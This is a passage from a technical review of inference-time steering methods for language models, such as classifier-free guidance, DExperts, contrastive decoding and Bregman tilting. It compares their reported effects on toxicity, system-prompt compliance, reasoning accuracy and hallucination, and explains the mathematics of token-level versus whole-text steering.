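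Human raters judged 56% of 400 unguided continuations and 44% of the guided ones toxic, with no significant difference in fluency or relevance. In an earlier side-by-side comparison of 100 pairs, raters more often preferred the unguided text for both fluency and relevance. Pei and colleagues set that comparison aside because it penalised even slight differences, but it suggests that guidance made the text somewhat worse.

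They also varied the strength, and the table converts their settings to γ. Perplexity here measures how unlikely the text is under GPT-3, so a higher number usually means less natural writing.

| γ | Toxicity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no guidance) | 0.375 | 63 |
| 1.5 | 0.329 | 61 |
| 2 | 0.299 | 69 |
| 3 | 0.274 | 83 |
| 4 | 0.236 | 97 |
| 5 | 0.230 | 139 |
| 6 | 0.213 | 198 |

The extra push is γ − 1. Doubling it from 1 to 2 increased the reduction in toxicity from 0.076 to 0.101, and doubling it again to 4 increased the reduction to 0.145. Perplexity rose from 69 to 83 and then to 139. Part of the reduction at high weights may occur because the text has stopped making sense, since gibberish contains little that a classifier would label toxic.

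For some goals, raising the guidance weight γ eventually lowers the success rate. When Pei and colleagues guided a model toward a prefix announcing negative sentiment, it turned positive film reviews negative 63% of the time at γ = 2 but only 47% at γ = 3. These figures call for some caution because γ = 1, which is by definition the same as ordinary prompting, scored 41% in this series and 31% in the paper's main comparison. That gap is larger than chance would normally produce with 1,000 prompts.

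A test of gender bias shows that the subtraction may remove something other than what the negative prompt names. The negative prompt was the prefix "The following text exhibits gender stereotypes", and the model chose a pronoun for people in 40 occupations. Pei and colleagues defined bias as the distance between the probability of a female pronoun and 50%. Guidance lowered the average bias from 0.201 to 0.157, but their figures for individual occupations show that it made female pronouns more likely in 33 of the 40. For mechanics the probability rose from 28% to 51%, which is the intended correction. For hairdressers it rose from 70% to 75%, and for salespeople it overshot, going from 48% to 68%. Eight of the ten occupations in which a female pronoun was already more likely moved further from 50%. For this model, steering away from "gender stereotypes" mostly made "she" more likely, and the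 average bias fell because most of the occupations had started below 50%.

### Guidance after preference training

Later work tested guidance on models that had learned to follow system prompts. To study how reliably models do this, Mu, Lu and colleagues (2025) collected real system prompts from OpenAI's GPT Store and HuggingChat. Each prompt contained an average of 5.1 checkable rules. They also gave five models of the time, including GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3-mini, a text game with up to 20 simple rules. Success rates approached zero as the number of rules grew. Newer models still have this difficulty, as GPT-5.5's failures with seven simultaneous rules show.

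For guidance, the negative prompt was the same conversation without the system prompt, so the subtraction isolated what the system prompt contributed. A plausibility cutoff removed tokens with less than a tenth of the top token's probability. Mu and colleagues used five tests:

- Handwritten cases: 239 user messages, some of which conflict with the system prompt.
- Distractors: 504 conversations filled with examples of unrelated tasks.
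- System-Rules: games and security tasks in which users try to make the model break a rule.
- TensorTrust: attacks from an online game in which players try to extract or bypass an access code.
- System-IFEval: precise requirements on the reply, such as a limit on words in capitals, placed in the system prompt.

They ran each test on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and on a version they had trained further, first on better examples and then with Direct Preference Optimization. The numbers are percentages of cases passed, and those for System-Rules come from the better of two negative prompts.

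| Test | Original, γ = 1 | Original, γ = 1.5 | Original, γ = 2 | Trained, γ = 1 | Trained, γ = 1.5 | Trained, γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten | 51.9 | 54.4 | 55.6 | 66.5 | 66.1 | 66.1 |
| Distractors | 63.3 | 78.2 | 76.8 | 81.3 | 82.1 | 83.9 |
| System-Rules | 62.3 | 63.5 | 63.3 | 85.3 | 85.9 | 86.1 |
| TensorTrust | 55.4 | 59.8 | 61.0 | 77.8 | 78.8 | 79.2 |
| System-IFEval | 66.6 | 75.5 | 75.1 | 84.0 | 85.1 | 83.4 |

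Guidance raised every score of the original model, but only the gains on distractors and System-IFEval clearly exceeded the statistical uncertainty. Most of the improvement was present at γ = 1.5, and three scores were slightly lower at γ = 2. On the trained model, guidance changed no score by more than three points, and all the changes were within the uncertainty. Even without guidance, the trained model beat the original model's best guided result on all five tests, and it did so without a second pass for every token.

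Mu and colleagues find it surprising that guidance works at all, since it takes the model away from the conditions of its training. They suggest that it amplifies the model's existing tendency to follow system prompts. Another of their results fits this explanation. When they moved the System-IFEval requirements from the system prompt to the user's message, the original model passed 77.9% of cases. With the requirements in the system prompt, guidance at its best weight raised the pass rate to 77.2%. The model could already meet the requirements but gave them too little weight when they were in the system prompt, and guidance corrected this. Preference training probably makes the same correction, which would explain why guidance had so little left to add.

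Two other inference-time methods did less well. Asking the model to correct its reply gave mixed results, and increasing its attention to the system prompt achieved little.

### Guiding only the uncertain tokens

Yang and colleagues asked whether guidance has to act on every token. In reasoning models, they found that wrong answers contained more high-entropy tokens than right ones, and that guidance seldom changed the top choice at low-entropy tokens. The guidance formula explains the rarity of these changes. Suppose γ is 1.5 and one token leads another by 99% to 1%. The second token can overtake the first only if its ratio p_pos/p_neg is more than 9,800 times the leader's. If the split is 60% to 40%, its ratio only has to be more than 2.25 times the leader's.

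The Minimal Test-Time Intervention method measures the entropy of each prediction and applies guidance only when it exceeds a threshold. At each uncertain token, it temporarily appends "OUTPUT ERROR" to the prompt and reply so far and uses the resulting prediction as the negative one, which avoids storing a second text. The table gives average scores on six benchmarks of knowledge, science, mathematics and programming, with γ at 1.5 and the entropy threshold at 0.5.

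| Model | No guidance | Every token | Uncertain tokens | Share of tokens guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 61.7% | 65.2% | 71.0% | 22% |
| Ling-mini-2.0 | 66.8% | 67.7% | 68.5% | 15% |
| Qwen3-8B | 79.4% | 79.4% | 82.8% | 31% |
| Qwen3-14B | 82.3% | 82.5% | 85.3% | 33% |
| Qwen3-32B | 88.7% | 86.0% | 89.6% | 31% |

Guiding every token either brought no real benefit to the three Qwen3 models or harmed their results, while guiding only the uncertain tokens helped all five models. The added time was modest. In the timing test, Qwen3-14B took 5,289 seconds with guidance and 4,547 without it.

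On the 2024 AIME mathematics competition, Qwen3-8B solved 73.8% of problems without guidance. Guidance at the uncertain tokens raised this to 78.3%, and guidance at the confident tokens lowered it to 71.7%. A long chain of reasoning contains thousands of confident tokens, so even rare disturbances there can add up. The AIME differences are partly noise. With the highest threshold, guidance acted on about one in 10,000 tokens in Ling-mini-2.0's answers, but accuracy still rose from 60% to 65%.

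The unwanted meaning of "OUTPUT ERROR" also explains only part of the improvement. Negative prompts such as "Invalid Logic" beat "OUTPUT CORRECT", as the theory predicts, but "OUTPUT CORRECT" and even the word "apple" still did better than no guidance. Yang and colleagues don't explain why. It may be that any disturbance helps a model stop repeating itself. The large gain of DeepSeek-R1-7B supports this, because the model used greedy decoding and often repeated itself. On one science benchmark, guidance raised its score from 29% to 52%.

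### Why text models seldom use guidance

Guidance is standard in image generators, but Li and colleagues note that it is not widely adopted for running language models. They give unreliable gains as one reason, and the evidence above supports this. The best weight varies from task to task, the benefit can disappear after preference training, and guidance at every token made Qwen3-32B worse. Such unreliable gains are a weak reason to run two passes per token, and further training adds no computation when the model runs.

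It is also hard to choose what to subtract. Image generators learn during training what to predict without a prompt, but chat models are always trained with one, so their prediction from an empty prompt may mean little. Li and colleagues tried a generic instruction to answer the question, but adding a request for a wrong answer worked better.

Diffusion language models, which start from a row of blanks called masks and fill in many positions at once, have a related problem. One guidance method masks the whole prompt to get the negative prediction. But *Global Context Guidance for Diffusion Large Language Models* (Jeon and Ham, 2026) points out that these models treat a mask as missing text to predict, so a masked prompt is not the same as no prompt. When Jeon and Ham tested this method on the model LLaDA-8B, accuracy on the science benchmark ARC fell from 43.3% to 42.4%, while the score on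 a test of physical common sense rose by about two points. *Adaptive Classifier-Free Guidance via Dynamic Low-Confidence Masking* (2025) had reported substantial gains for LLaDA from masking only the tokens the model was least confident about. Jeon and Ham's own method, which strengthens parts of the network that attend to distant text, needs no second pass and outperformed both masking methods. *How to Guide Your Language Flow* (2026), a study of another kind of diffusion language model, also says that guidance has been hard to transfer from images to language.

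Guidance requires the model's logits at every step. Pei and colleagues noted in 2023 that getting them through commercial interfaces such as OpenAI's was inconvenient, so users of a closed model depend on its provider to offer guidance.

Researchers are still developing the idea, often by combining it with other methods. *PromptCD* (2026) contrasts a prompt that encourages a behaviour with one that discourages it. In *SyRuP*, Kim, Kang and Kim (2026) contrast the model's predictions with and without the system prompt, add the result to the score from a small trained reward model, and use the total to choose among the most likely tokens. They report that this method improves compliance with system prompts more than prompting or other decoding methods do, but takes moderately more time.

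Li and colleagues apply the contrast during training instead. Reinforcement learning usually gives a whole reply one reward and credits every token equally. Their method scores the reply under the ordinary prompt and under one that asks for a wrong answer, then assigns more of the reward or penalty to the tokens where the two predictions differ most. It outperformed two standard training methods in tests on image generation and on reasoning about images. The model writes its replies without guidance, both during training on reasoning and afterwards, so only training requires the extra scoring pass.

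## How can a model of bad text be subtracted, and does the subtraction do the work?

Guidance subtracts what a model predicts under a negative prompt, so it depends on how well the model understands a description of the unwanted text. A developer who has examples of such text can train a separate model on them and subtract that model's predictions instead. Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DEXPERTS*, trained an anti-expert on unwanted text and an expert on wanted text. A program runs both alongside the base model, which is the one to be steered, and combines the three sets of logits at every token:

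z + α (z₊ − z₋).

Here z comes from the base model, z₊ from the expert and z₋ from the anti-expert, and α sets the strength. After the softmax, each token's probability is proportional to

p0 × (p₊ / p₋)^α.

This is the tilted distribution for a single token, with log(p₊/p₋) as the score and 1/α as the KL coefficient β. The base model's weight stays at 1 for every α. In guidance, the model under the positive prompt is both base and expert, so raising γ also raises the weight on the base model's distribution.

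### Steering GPT-2 away from toxic text

Liu and colleagues tested the method on GPT-2 Large, a model from 2019. They trained the anti-expert on about 160,000 online comments that at least half of the annotators had marked as toxic, and the expert on about 1.4 million comments that no annotator had marked. They set α = 2 and generated 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens for each of 10,000 harmless prompts.

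In the table, toxicity is the share of prompts for which a classifier flagged at least one of the 25 continuations as toxic. Perplexity is measured with the larger GPT-2 XL. Diversity is the number of different three-word sequences in the continuations, divided by their length.

| Version | Toxicity | Perplexity | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model alone | 0.520 | 25.5 | 0.85 |
| Expert alone | 0.464 | 40.6 | 0.86 |
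| Base model and anti-expert | 0.191 | 52.0 | 0.73 |
| Base model, expert and anti-expert | 0.128 | 32.4 | 0.84 |
| The same, with small expert and anti-expert | 0.118 | 38.2 | 0.83 |

The expert alone was only slightly less toxic than the base model, so most of the reduction came from the contrast with the anti-expert. The expert and anti-expert could also be much smaller than the base model, with some loss of fluency.

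Human raters saw a smaller effect when they compared single continuations. They judged the steered one less toxic 10% more often than the unsteered one, and found the two equally fluent. The toxicity measure counts a prompt if any of its 25 continuations is toxic, so most single continuations were probably harmless even without steering.

With only about 650 toxic comments and three minutes of training, the method roughly matched the best earlier one. It also works on a closed model whose provider reveals only the 100 most likely tokens. Liu and colleagues used it through such an interface to lower the toxicity of GPT-3 Ada from 0.515 to 0.111.

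### Why the expert should match the anti-expert

Without an expert, the formula becomes (1 + α) z − α z₋. This is the guidance formula with the anti-expert in place of the negative prompt and γ = 1 + α, which is 3 in this experiment. Decoding this way lowered toxicity substantially but doubled the perplexity and made the text less varied. Liu and colleagues suggest that the base model and the anti-expert make a less effective contrast than an expert and an anti-expert do.

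A simplified calculation shows why. GPT-2 learned from web pages and the anti-expert from comments, so the two models differ in more than toxicity. Suppose that training on comments of any kind adds d to a token's logit, and that training on toxic ones adds a further t. The expert's logit is then z + d and the anti-expert's is z + d + t. The two formulas give

- with the expert: z + α (d − d − t) = z − αt
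- without the expert: z − α (d + t).

A matched expert cancels whatever the two kinds of training text have in common. For example, a harmless word that is common in comments might have d = 1 and t = 0. With the expert, the word's logit does not change. Without the expert, its logit falls by 2 at α = 2, which divides the word's odds by 7.4.

An experiment on sentiment shows that steering away from one quality does not necessarily produce its opposite. Liu and colleagues trained one model on positive film reviews and another on negative ones, then chose prompts that GPT-2 had continued negatively all 25 times. Subtracting only the negative model, at α = 2, made 4% of the continuations positive. Using both models, at α = 3.2, made 36% positive. The positive model alone reached 44%, but it tended to turn every text toward films, and its perplexity was 64, compared with 46 for both models together.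 The researchers chose 3.2 because higher values reduced fluency more for a smaller gain in positive sentiment.

### Contrastive decoding and the plausibility cutoff

Contrastive decoding, which Xiang Lisa Li and colleagues introduced in 2022, needs no examples of bad text. It subtracts a small general-purpose model, called the amateur, from a larger one. Small models are more prone to repetition and incoherence, as Sen, Dasgupta and Waghela (2025), in *Multi-Amateur Contrastive Decoding for Text Generation*, explain, so a token that the amateur favours is more likely to be part of such a fault. The score of a token is

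log p_large − log p_amateur.

Like the ratio in guidance, this score doesn't reflect the token's absolute probability. Contrastive decoding therefore adds a plausibility cutoff, which removes every token whose probability under the large model is below a set fraction of the top token's, commonly a tenth. Shao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Detoxification for LLM*, write the same rule in logits. With a fraction of 0.1, a token is kept if its logit is no more than 2.3 below the highest.

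In the three-token example of guidance, the wanted token has a probability of 60%, which sets the cutoff at 6% and removes the stray token. At γ = 3, the wanted token then has 95% and the unwanted one 5%. With the cutoff alone, they would have 61% and 39%. Here the subtraction lowers the unwanted token's probability, and the cutoff only keeps the stray token from becoming the most likely.

The cutoff also limits what a subtraction can change. If the top token has a probability above 10/11, or about 91%, all the other tokens together have less than a tenth of that, so only the top token passes the cutoff. The model then outputs that token whatever the amateur predicts, so the cutoff can prevent the subtraction from removing an unwanted token with a high probability. Even without a subtraction, the cutoff makes sampling more like greedy decoding.

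DExperts applies a related rule before it adds the other logits, keeping only the most likely tokens that together make up 90% of the base model's probability.

Later methods change which models they subtract or what they use the subtraction for. Sen and colleagues propose subtracting several amateur models at once, each with a different fault. Shao and colleagues use a small toxic model to rewrite training data instead of steering replies. They lower the scores of only the tokens that the toxic model favours most strongly over the base model, by a multiple of the absolute value of the toxic model's logit. Because the zero point of logits is arbitrary, the size of this penalty is partly arbitrary.

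Training on the rewritten data still lowered GPT2-XL's toxicity probability from 0.42 to 0.18. However, the process also uses a rewriting prompt and picks among several candidates with a toxicity classifier, so this drop does not isolate the effect of the subtraction.

### What a weighted sum of logits optimises

Dekoninck and colleagues prove a theorem that covers most of these formulas. Take several distributions Q₁, Q₂ and so on over the next token, with weights w₁, w₂ and so on. The task is to find the distribution P that minimises

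w₁ KL(P‖Q₁) + w₂ KL(P‖Q₂) + …

If the weights add up to a positive number W, the solution is

log P = (w₁ log Q₁ + w₂ log Q₂ + …) / W − C,

where C is a constant. The proof resembles the one for the tilted distribution: the objective reduces to W × KL(P‖R) plus a constant, where R is the distribution on the right-hand side.

In DExperts the weights are 1, α and −α, and in guidance they are γ and −(γ − 1). Both sets add up to 1, so no rescaling is needed. The theorem also covers mixtures of models trained on different rewards.

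According to an appendix, all the distributions must cover the same tokens and give each one a probability above zero, so a small anti-expert needs the same vocabulary as the base model. The weights may differ from token to token, but their sum W must be positive and the same for every token.

To see what happens otherwise, write A for a token's weighted sum of log-probabilities. The objective is then

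W Σ P log P − Σ P A.

When W is positive, the first term favours spreading probability over many tokens. When W is zero, that term vanishes, and the best P puts all its probability on the token with the highest A. When W is negative, the first term penalises any spread, so the best P is the same. Dekoninck and colleagues note that a negative sum amounts to maximising a KL divergence, which they do not consider meaningful in practice.

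The original contrastive decoding score gives the large model a weight of 1 and the amateur a weight of −1, so the weights sum to zero. Applying the softmax to these scores still produces a distribution to sample from, but that distribution does not solve the theorem's problem. Nothing in the score keeps the output close to the large model, so the cutoff must do so. The version that Shao and colleagues describe uses weights of 1 + k and −k, which sum to 1.

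Dividing by W can also make a penalty much stronger than it looks. Dekoninck and colleagues tested the formula M − 0.6 M_toxic, where M is the model's ordinary prediction and M_toxic is its prediction when prompted to be toxic. These weights add up to 0.4. Dividing by 0.4 gives 2.5 and −1.5, which is guidance at γ = 2.5. In general, subtracting with weight w has the effect of an extra push of w / (1 − w):

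| Weight in the formula | Extra push (γ − 1) |
|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1.5 |
| 0.8 | 4 |
| 0.96 | 24 |
| 0.99 | 99 |

Positive weights have more predictable effects. When Dekoninck and colleagues combined prompts for qualities such as happiness and simplicity, classifier scores for most qualities rose roughly in line with each quality's share of the total weight. Doubling a weight does not double its share, though. If the other weights add up to 2, raising one weight from 1 to 2 raises its share from a third to a half.

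Each extra model or prompt also adds computation. To reduce it, Dekoninck and colleagues use one part of the formula to draft several tokens, then check them against the other parts in a single pass. They redraw rejected tokens in a way that preserves the intended distribution. For a formula with four terms, this cut model runs per token from 4 to 1.44 and the time from 97 to 46 milliseconds. The saving shrinks as the weights grow, because more drafted tokens are rejected.

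### Gentler ways to subtract

A cutoff removes unlikely tokens completely. Two other methods keep them but stop the subtraction from inflating their probabilities.

The union operator of Dekoninck and colleagues takes the larger of two probabilities for each token and rescales the results. With a positive weight, it favours tokens likely under either of two prompts. Subtracting the union of M_toxic and M lowers only the tokens that are more likely under the toxic prompt and leaves the proportions among the others unchanged. In the three-token example, only the unwanted token is more likely under the negative prompt, so the stray token gets no boost from being extremely rare there.

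To test this, Dekoninck and colleagues generated replies to 2,000 toxic messages from the website 4chan. The average toxicity score of Llama-2-13B was 0.288 without steering, 0.208 with plain subtraction at a weight of 0.6, and 0.201 with the union at 0.96. Raising the union's weight to 0.99 roughly quadrupled the extra push but lowered toxicity only to 0.186. With Pythia-12B, the same change had no effect (0.170 and 0.171).

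The main benefit of the union was fluency. On Pythia, plain subtraction raised perplexity from 22.9 to 32.4, while the union at 0.96 left it at 22.9. GPT-4, as judge, preferred the union's replies in 41% of cases and those from plain subtraction in 33%. On Llama, the union's replies had a perplexity of 11.1 under the unsteered model, lower than the 13.5 for that model's own replies. This suggests that the formula also narrows the model's choice of words, which may account for part of the drop in toxicity.

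Block, Mokhtari and Shakkottai (2026), in *Guiding LLMs at Inference Time via Bregman Tilting*, change the price of moving away from the base model. The exponential weight in the tilted distribution follows from using the KL divergence as that price, and the KL divergence charges very little for multiplying a tiny probability by a large factor. Bregman divergences are a wider family of distance measures that includes the KL divergence. Block and colleagues tested one that weighs the relative change of every token equally, however rare the token is. If p is a token's original probability, s its score and η the strength, the two rules are

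- exponential weight: log P = log p + ηs − c
- Bregman tilting, in this version: 1/P = 1/p − ηs + c.

In each case, the constant c makes the probabilities add up to one.

The second rule has little effect on rare tokens because their reciprocals are large. In the three-token example with η = 2, which corresponds to γ = 3, the stray token's reciprocal is 100, and its score reduces this by only 9.2. The wanted token's reciprocal is 1.67, and its score removes most of this, 1.39. The table compares the methods' results at this strength.

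| Token | No steering | Plain guidance | With cutoff | With union | Bregman tilting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wanted | 60% | 2% | 95% | 82% | 78% |
| Unwanted | 39% | 0.1% | 5% | 17% | 21% |
| Stray | 1% | 98% | 0% | 1% | 1% |

Bregman tilting lowers the unwanted token's probability the least, but it still works at much higher settings. At η = 10, the wanted token has a probability of 92%, and the stray token is still below 2%.

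Block and colleagues used the method to help Qwen3-4B, a small model from 2025, correct its own work. The model attempted a problem, received feedback and tried again, for five rounds. The score compared its predictions with and without the feedback in the prompt, so the contrast was not between good and bad text. Across four programming and mathematics benchmarks and two ways of prompting, the exponential weight raised the share of correct answers by about 3 percentage points over prompting alone. Bregman tilting added about 1 more by handling rare tokens better, so most of the gain came from the contrast itself.

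### Tests with only the cutoff, or with random noise

Many of these methods combine a subtraction with a cutoff, so a better score does not prove that the subtraction helped. In *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs*, Bendre, Gupta and colleagues (2026) separated the two in models that describe images. These models sometimes hallucinate, which here means naming objects that are not in the picture.

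Each of the three remedies examined subtracts what the same model predicts under worse conditions. Visual Contrastive Decoding (VCD) adds noise to the image, Instruction Contrastive Decoding (ICD) adds a misleading instruction, and Self-Introspective Decoding (SID) keeps only the least informative parts of the image. The formula is guidance at γ = 2, followed by a cutoff of 0.1. The table shows the percentage of captions for 500 images that mentioned an object not in the image.

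| Method | LLaVA-v1.5-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | InternVL3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 57.4 | 31.2 | 33.5 |
| VCD, with cutoff | 57.2 | 28.8 | 33.5 |
| SID, with cutoff | 51.8 | 29.6 | 33.2 |
| Cutoff alone | 53.4 | 23.5 | 29.7 |
| Greedy decoding | 50.0 | 22.8 | 29.4 |

The cutoff alone did better than the full method in five of six comparisons, so in those cases the subtraction made the captions worse. The exception is SID on LLaVA, where the full method did better by eight captions out of 500. Greedy decoding was best throughout. Invented objects often come from less likely tokens, which random sampling sometimes picks and greedy decoding avoids.

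Bendre and colleagues also replaced the subtraction with random noise of the same average size and spread, and kept the cutoff. On LLaVA, replacing VCD's adjustment with noise lowered the error rate from 57.2% to 51.4%, while replacing SID's barely changed it (51.8% to 51.5%). The cutoff alone gave 53.4%. There is no reason for noise to improve a caption, so its apparent advantage over the cutoff alone gives an idea of how much these scores vary by chance.

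A third test, run only on LLaVA, used 9,000 questions about whether an object was in the picture. A useful contrast should push harder against "yes" when the object is absent. The AUC measures this as the probability that a randomly chosen wrong "yes" receives a stronger push against it than a randomly chosen correct one, so chance is 0.5. VCD scored 0.523, ICD 0.639 and SID 0.691. VCD moved 96.5% of the wrong answers further toward "yes". Adding one constant to the "yes" logit on every question gave higher accuracy than any of the three methods.

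This is largely because the model can still mostly identify which objects are present, even with a noisy image or a misleading instruction. Subtracting these degraded predictions therefore cancels much of the information it should bring out.

### Some contrasts do carry information

Part of this criticism is too sweeping. Only the gaps between logits affect the probabilities, so what matters is whether the subtraction raised real objects more than invented ones. Bendre and colleagues instead stress that it raised the logits of invented objects more often than it lowered them. By the paper's own averages, SID raised real objects more in all three models, and on LLaVA they gained 0.85 against 0.27 for invented objects. VCD shifted the gap towards invented objects in all three.

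Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CONCOR*, measured this gap directly. They gave image models 2,000 questions with five possible objects and recorded the logits before any cutoff, so the cutoff could not account for the results. They also tested AvisC, a method that alters the model's representation of the image. The table shows the results for LLaVA-1.5-7B on questions with one correct object. The second column is the share of questions on which the contrast favoured the correct object over the others, and α is the weight of the contrast.

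| Method | Contrast favours the correct object | Accuracy, α = 1 | Accuracy, α = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No contrast | – | 71.1% | 71.1% |
| VCD | 41.6% | 69.2% | 63.3% |
| ICD | 93.6% | 77.5% | 83.2% |
| SID | 74.7% | 81.5% | 77.2% |
| AvisC | 98.3% | 83.1% | 87.2% |

Tripling the weight helped the two methods whose contrast nearly always favoured the correct object. It harmed SID, whose contrast was strong but favoured the wrong object on a quarter of the questions. At α = 1, SID corrected 288 answers and made 81 correct ones wrong, while ICD corrected 135 and made only 8 wrong. A larger weight cannot fix a contrast that favours the wrong object, and whether a method's contrast does so depends on the model. When Chen and colleagues used InstructBLIP-13B, ICD's contrast favoured the correct object on only 5.6% of questions, and accuracy fell from 21.8% to 12.8%.

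This test has no noise control, however, and a contrast that only exaggerated the model's existing preferences would also score well when those preferences are mostly right. The model's choice among five listed objects is also easier to influence than a whole caption. Chen and colleagues found that adding the cutoff reduced invented objects with all four methods.

### Does the criticism apply to text-only models?

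Yu, So and Park (2026), in *LoopCD*, ran a noise control on text models. They studied looped models, which pass their internal state through the same layers repeatedly before they predict a token. Huginn-0125 does this 32 times and Ouro-1.4B four times. LoopCD subtracts the prediction after an early loop from the final one, with a weight of 0.1 to 0.3 and a cutoff of 0.1. The control, NoiseCD, adds random noise to the final internal state and subtracts the prediction that results. Some of the scores, in percent, were:

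| Model and test | Greedy decoding | NoiseCD | LoopCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huginn, GSM8K (arithmetic) | 33.2 | 33.4 | 36.6 |
| Huginn, HumanEval (programming) | 24.4 | 23.8 | 30.5 |
| Huginn, MBPP (programming) | 40.7 | 42.6 | 42.1 |
| Ouro, GSM8K | 78.7 | 77.0 | 81.1 |
| Ouro, HumanEval | 69.5 | 72.0 | 74.4 |
| Ouro, StrategyQA (common sense) | 64.0 | 64.7 | 66.8 |

LoopCD beat greedy decoding on all 18 scores in the paper and the noise control on all but Huginn's MBPP score. Some of these scores come from grading the same answers in two ways, so the 18 are not independent tests. The cutoff, which Bendre and colleagues found to explain the gains for image captions, cannot explain the gains over greedy decoding here, because it never removes the top token and so cannot change greedy output. Any improvement must come from the subtraction changing which token ranks first.

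The noise control was not entirely fair, because Yu and colleagues reported the best of several settings for LoopCD on each test but ran NoiseCD at one fixed setting. The bias seems small on Huginn. With the noise control's weight of 0.3 and the early prediction always taken from loop 8, LoopCD still scored 36.4% on GSM8K and 30.5% on HumanEval. Taking the early prediction from loop 20 instead lowered the scores to 32.9% and 25.0%, close to those of greedy decoding. The gain therefore depends on which prediction the program subtracts, as expected if the contrast carries information. As with guidance, much of the gain came from a few difficult tokens. Applying LoopCD only to the 11% of tokens on which Huginn's predictions were unstable across loops produced most of the improvement on GSM8K.

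DExperts also holds up against this criticism, although Liu and colleagues did not design it to test this question. The models they compared it with also sampled from the top 90% of probability, so the cutoff cannot explain the fall in toxicity from 0.520 to 0.128. The full method also did not make the text less varied, as a shift toward greedy decoding would have. The sentiment experiment is stronger evidence, because changing the sign of the adjustment moved the output in opposite directions, which neither a cutoff nor random noise could do. On neutral prompts, GPT-2 wrote positive continuations 50% of the time. Adding the difference between the positive and negative models raised this to 94%, and subtracting it lowered this to 4%.

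The choice of what to subtract also matters in Block and colleagues' experiments. When they contrasted the model's prediction with one from a prompt containing only the question, the method could fail to beat ordinary prompting. They explain that this contrast also rewards tokens for agreeing with the previous attempt, whether or not it was right.

The criticism therefore does not hold for text models in general. DExperts trains its expert and anti-expert on texts that people sorted by the quality at issue, so the difference between the two models tracks that quality much better than a blurred image tracks invented objects. The case for subtracting a small amateur model is less clear. Sen and colleagues report that contrastive decoding produces more coherent text than nucleus sampling or greedy decoding, but the three methods restrict the choice of tokens in different ways. Only a comparison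 with the same cutoff and no subtraction would show how much the amateur contributes.

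## Why does steering each token not steer the whole text?

Guidance and DExperts weight and rescale the candidate tokens at every step, whereas the tilted distribution weights complete texts and rescales once. Even with the same weights, the two procedures usually produce different texts, because token-by-token steering does not account for what is likely to follow each candidate.

### The missing factor

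Let w(y) = exp(s(y)/β) be the weight of a complete text y, so that the tilted distribution is p(y) = p0(y) w(y) / Z. For an unfinished text x, let V(x) be the average weight of the complete texts that the reference model would make from it. Researchers call V a value function. The probability that a text from the tilted distribution begins with x is the sum of p0(y) w(y) / Z over all texts that begin that way, which equals

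p0(x) V(x) / Z.

Dividing the same expression for x followed by a token v by this one gives the probability of the next token:

p(v | x) = p0(v | x) × V(xv) / V(x).

A program could therefore sample exactly from the tilted distribution one token at a time if it had the expected weight of the finished text for each candidate token.

In guidance and DExperts, the weight of a text is a product with one factor, w(v | x), for each token. The formula then becomes

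p(v | x) ∝ p0(v | x) × w(v | x) × F(xv),

where F(xv) is the average product of the weights of all the tokens still to come. Tan, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Beam Search as Test-Time Self-Distillation via Counterfactual Contexts*, call this factor the future correction. Token-by-token steering sets it to 1, which is always right only for the last token.

The error comes in through the rescaling. At each step, the program divides by a normaliser, the sum of p0(v | x) w(v | x) over all tokens v. A text of T tokens therefore ends up with the probability

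p0(y) w(y) / (N₁ × N₂ × … × N_T),

where N₁ to N_T are the normalisers at its steps. Each depends on what the model has already written. If the early tokens lead to a point where most continuations carry a heavy penalty, the next normaliser is small, and dividing by it raises the text's probability again. The result matches the tilted distribution only if the product of the normalisers is the same for every text, so Sanchez and colleagues' claim that the two levels agree does not hold in general.

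### An example with two steps

Suppose a text consists of a first token, A or B, and an ending. The reference model gives A and B equal probability. The ending is bad 90% of the time after A and 10% of the time after B. Bad endings have weight 0.1 and good endings have weight 1, so the expected weight is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.19 after A and 0.91 after B.

The penalty applies only to endings, so token-by-token steering doesn't favor B at the first step, and half the texts start with A. After A, the bad ending has a weighted probability of 0.09 and the good one 0.1, so 47% of these texts end badly, compared with 1% of those that start with B. Overall, 24% of texts have a bad ending.

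Steering the whole text multiplies A by 0.19 and B by 0.91 at the first step, which lowers A's share to 17%. The second step is the same as before, and 9% of texts end badly.

| Text | Reference model | Token by token | Whole text |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, bad ending | 45% | 24% | 8% |
| A, good ending | 5% | 26% | 9% |
| B, bad ending | 5% | 0.5% | 1% |
| B, good ending | 45% | 49% | 82% |

The tilted distribution makes both texts with good endings 1.8 times as common as before. Token-by-token steering makes the unusual one, a good ending after A, five times as common and barely changes how common the other is. This happens because, once the model has picked A, it has to write a good ending, which seldom follows A.

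A stronger penalty removes the bad endings but does not correct the first token:

| Weight of a bad ending | Token by token: bad endings | Token by token: starts with A | Whole text: bad endings | Whole text: starts with A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no steering) | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.1 | 24% | 50% | 9% | 17% |
| 0.01 | 4% | 50% | 1% | 11% |
| 0 (total ban) | 0% | 50% | 0% | 10% |

Under a total ban, neither method produces a bad ending, but token-by-token steering moves further from the reference model. Its KL divergence is 1.20, compared with 0.69 for whole-text steering. Grammar rules that remove forbidden tokens one at a time distort the output in the same way.

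The example is extreme because the score depends only on the last token. An anti-expert trained on bad texts would have learned that they often begin with A, so subtracting its logits would make A less likely at the first step. Contrasting models or prompts therefore adjusts somewhat for later tokens, but generally not by the right amount.

### The gap in a real model

Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo*, measured the gap between steering each token and steering the whole text, using two wanted prompts and no subtraction. They gave GPT-2 the prompts "My favorite physicist is" and "My favorite author is" and looked for completions that were likely under both. They scored 200 completions in two ways. The first score multiplied the two predictions at each token and rescaled the result before moving to the next. The second multiplied the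 finished completion's probabilities under the two prompts.

They compared both scores with the probability of each completion after "My favorite physicist and author is". The correlation was 0.958 for the whole-text score and 0.090, indistinguishable from zero, for the token-by-token score. Rescaling at every token favoured completions such as "a great guy", because "a" is a likely next word under both prompts. It gave too little probability to "Carl Sagan", which is a good answer to both prompts only when the full name is considered.

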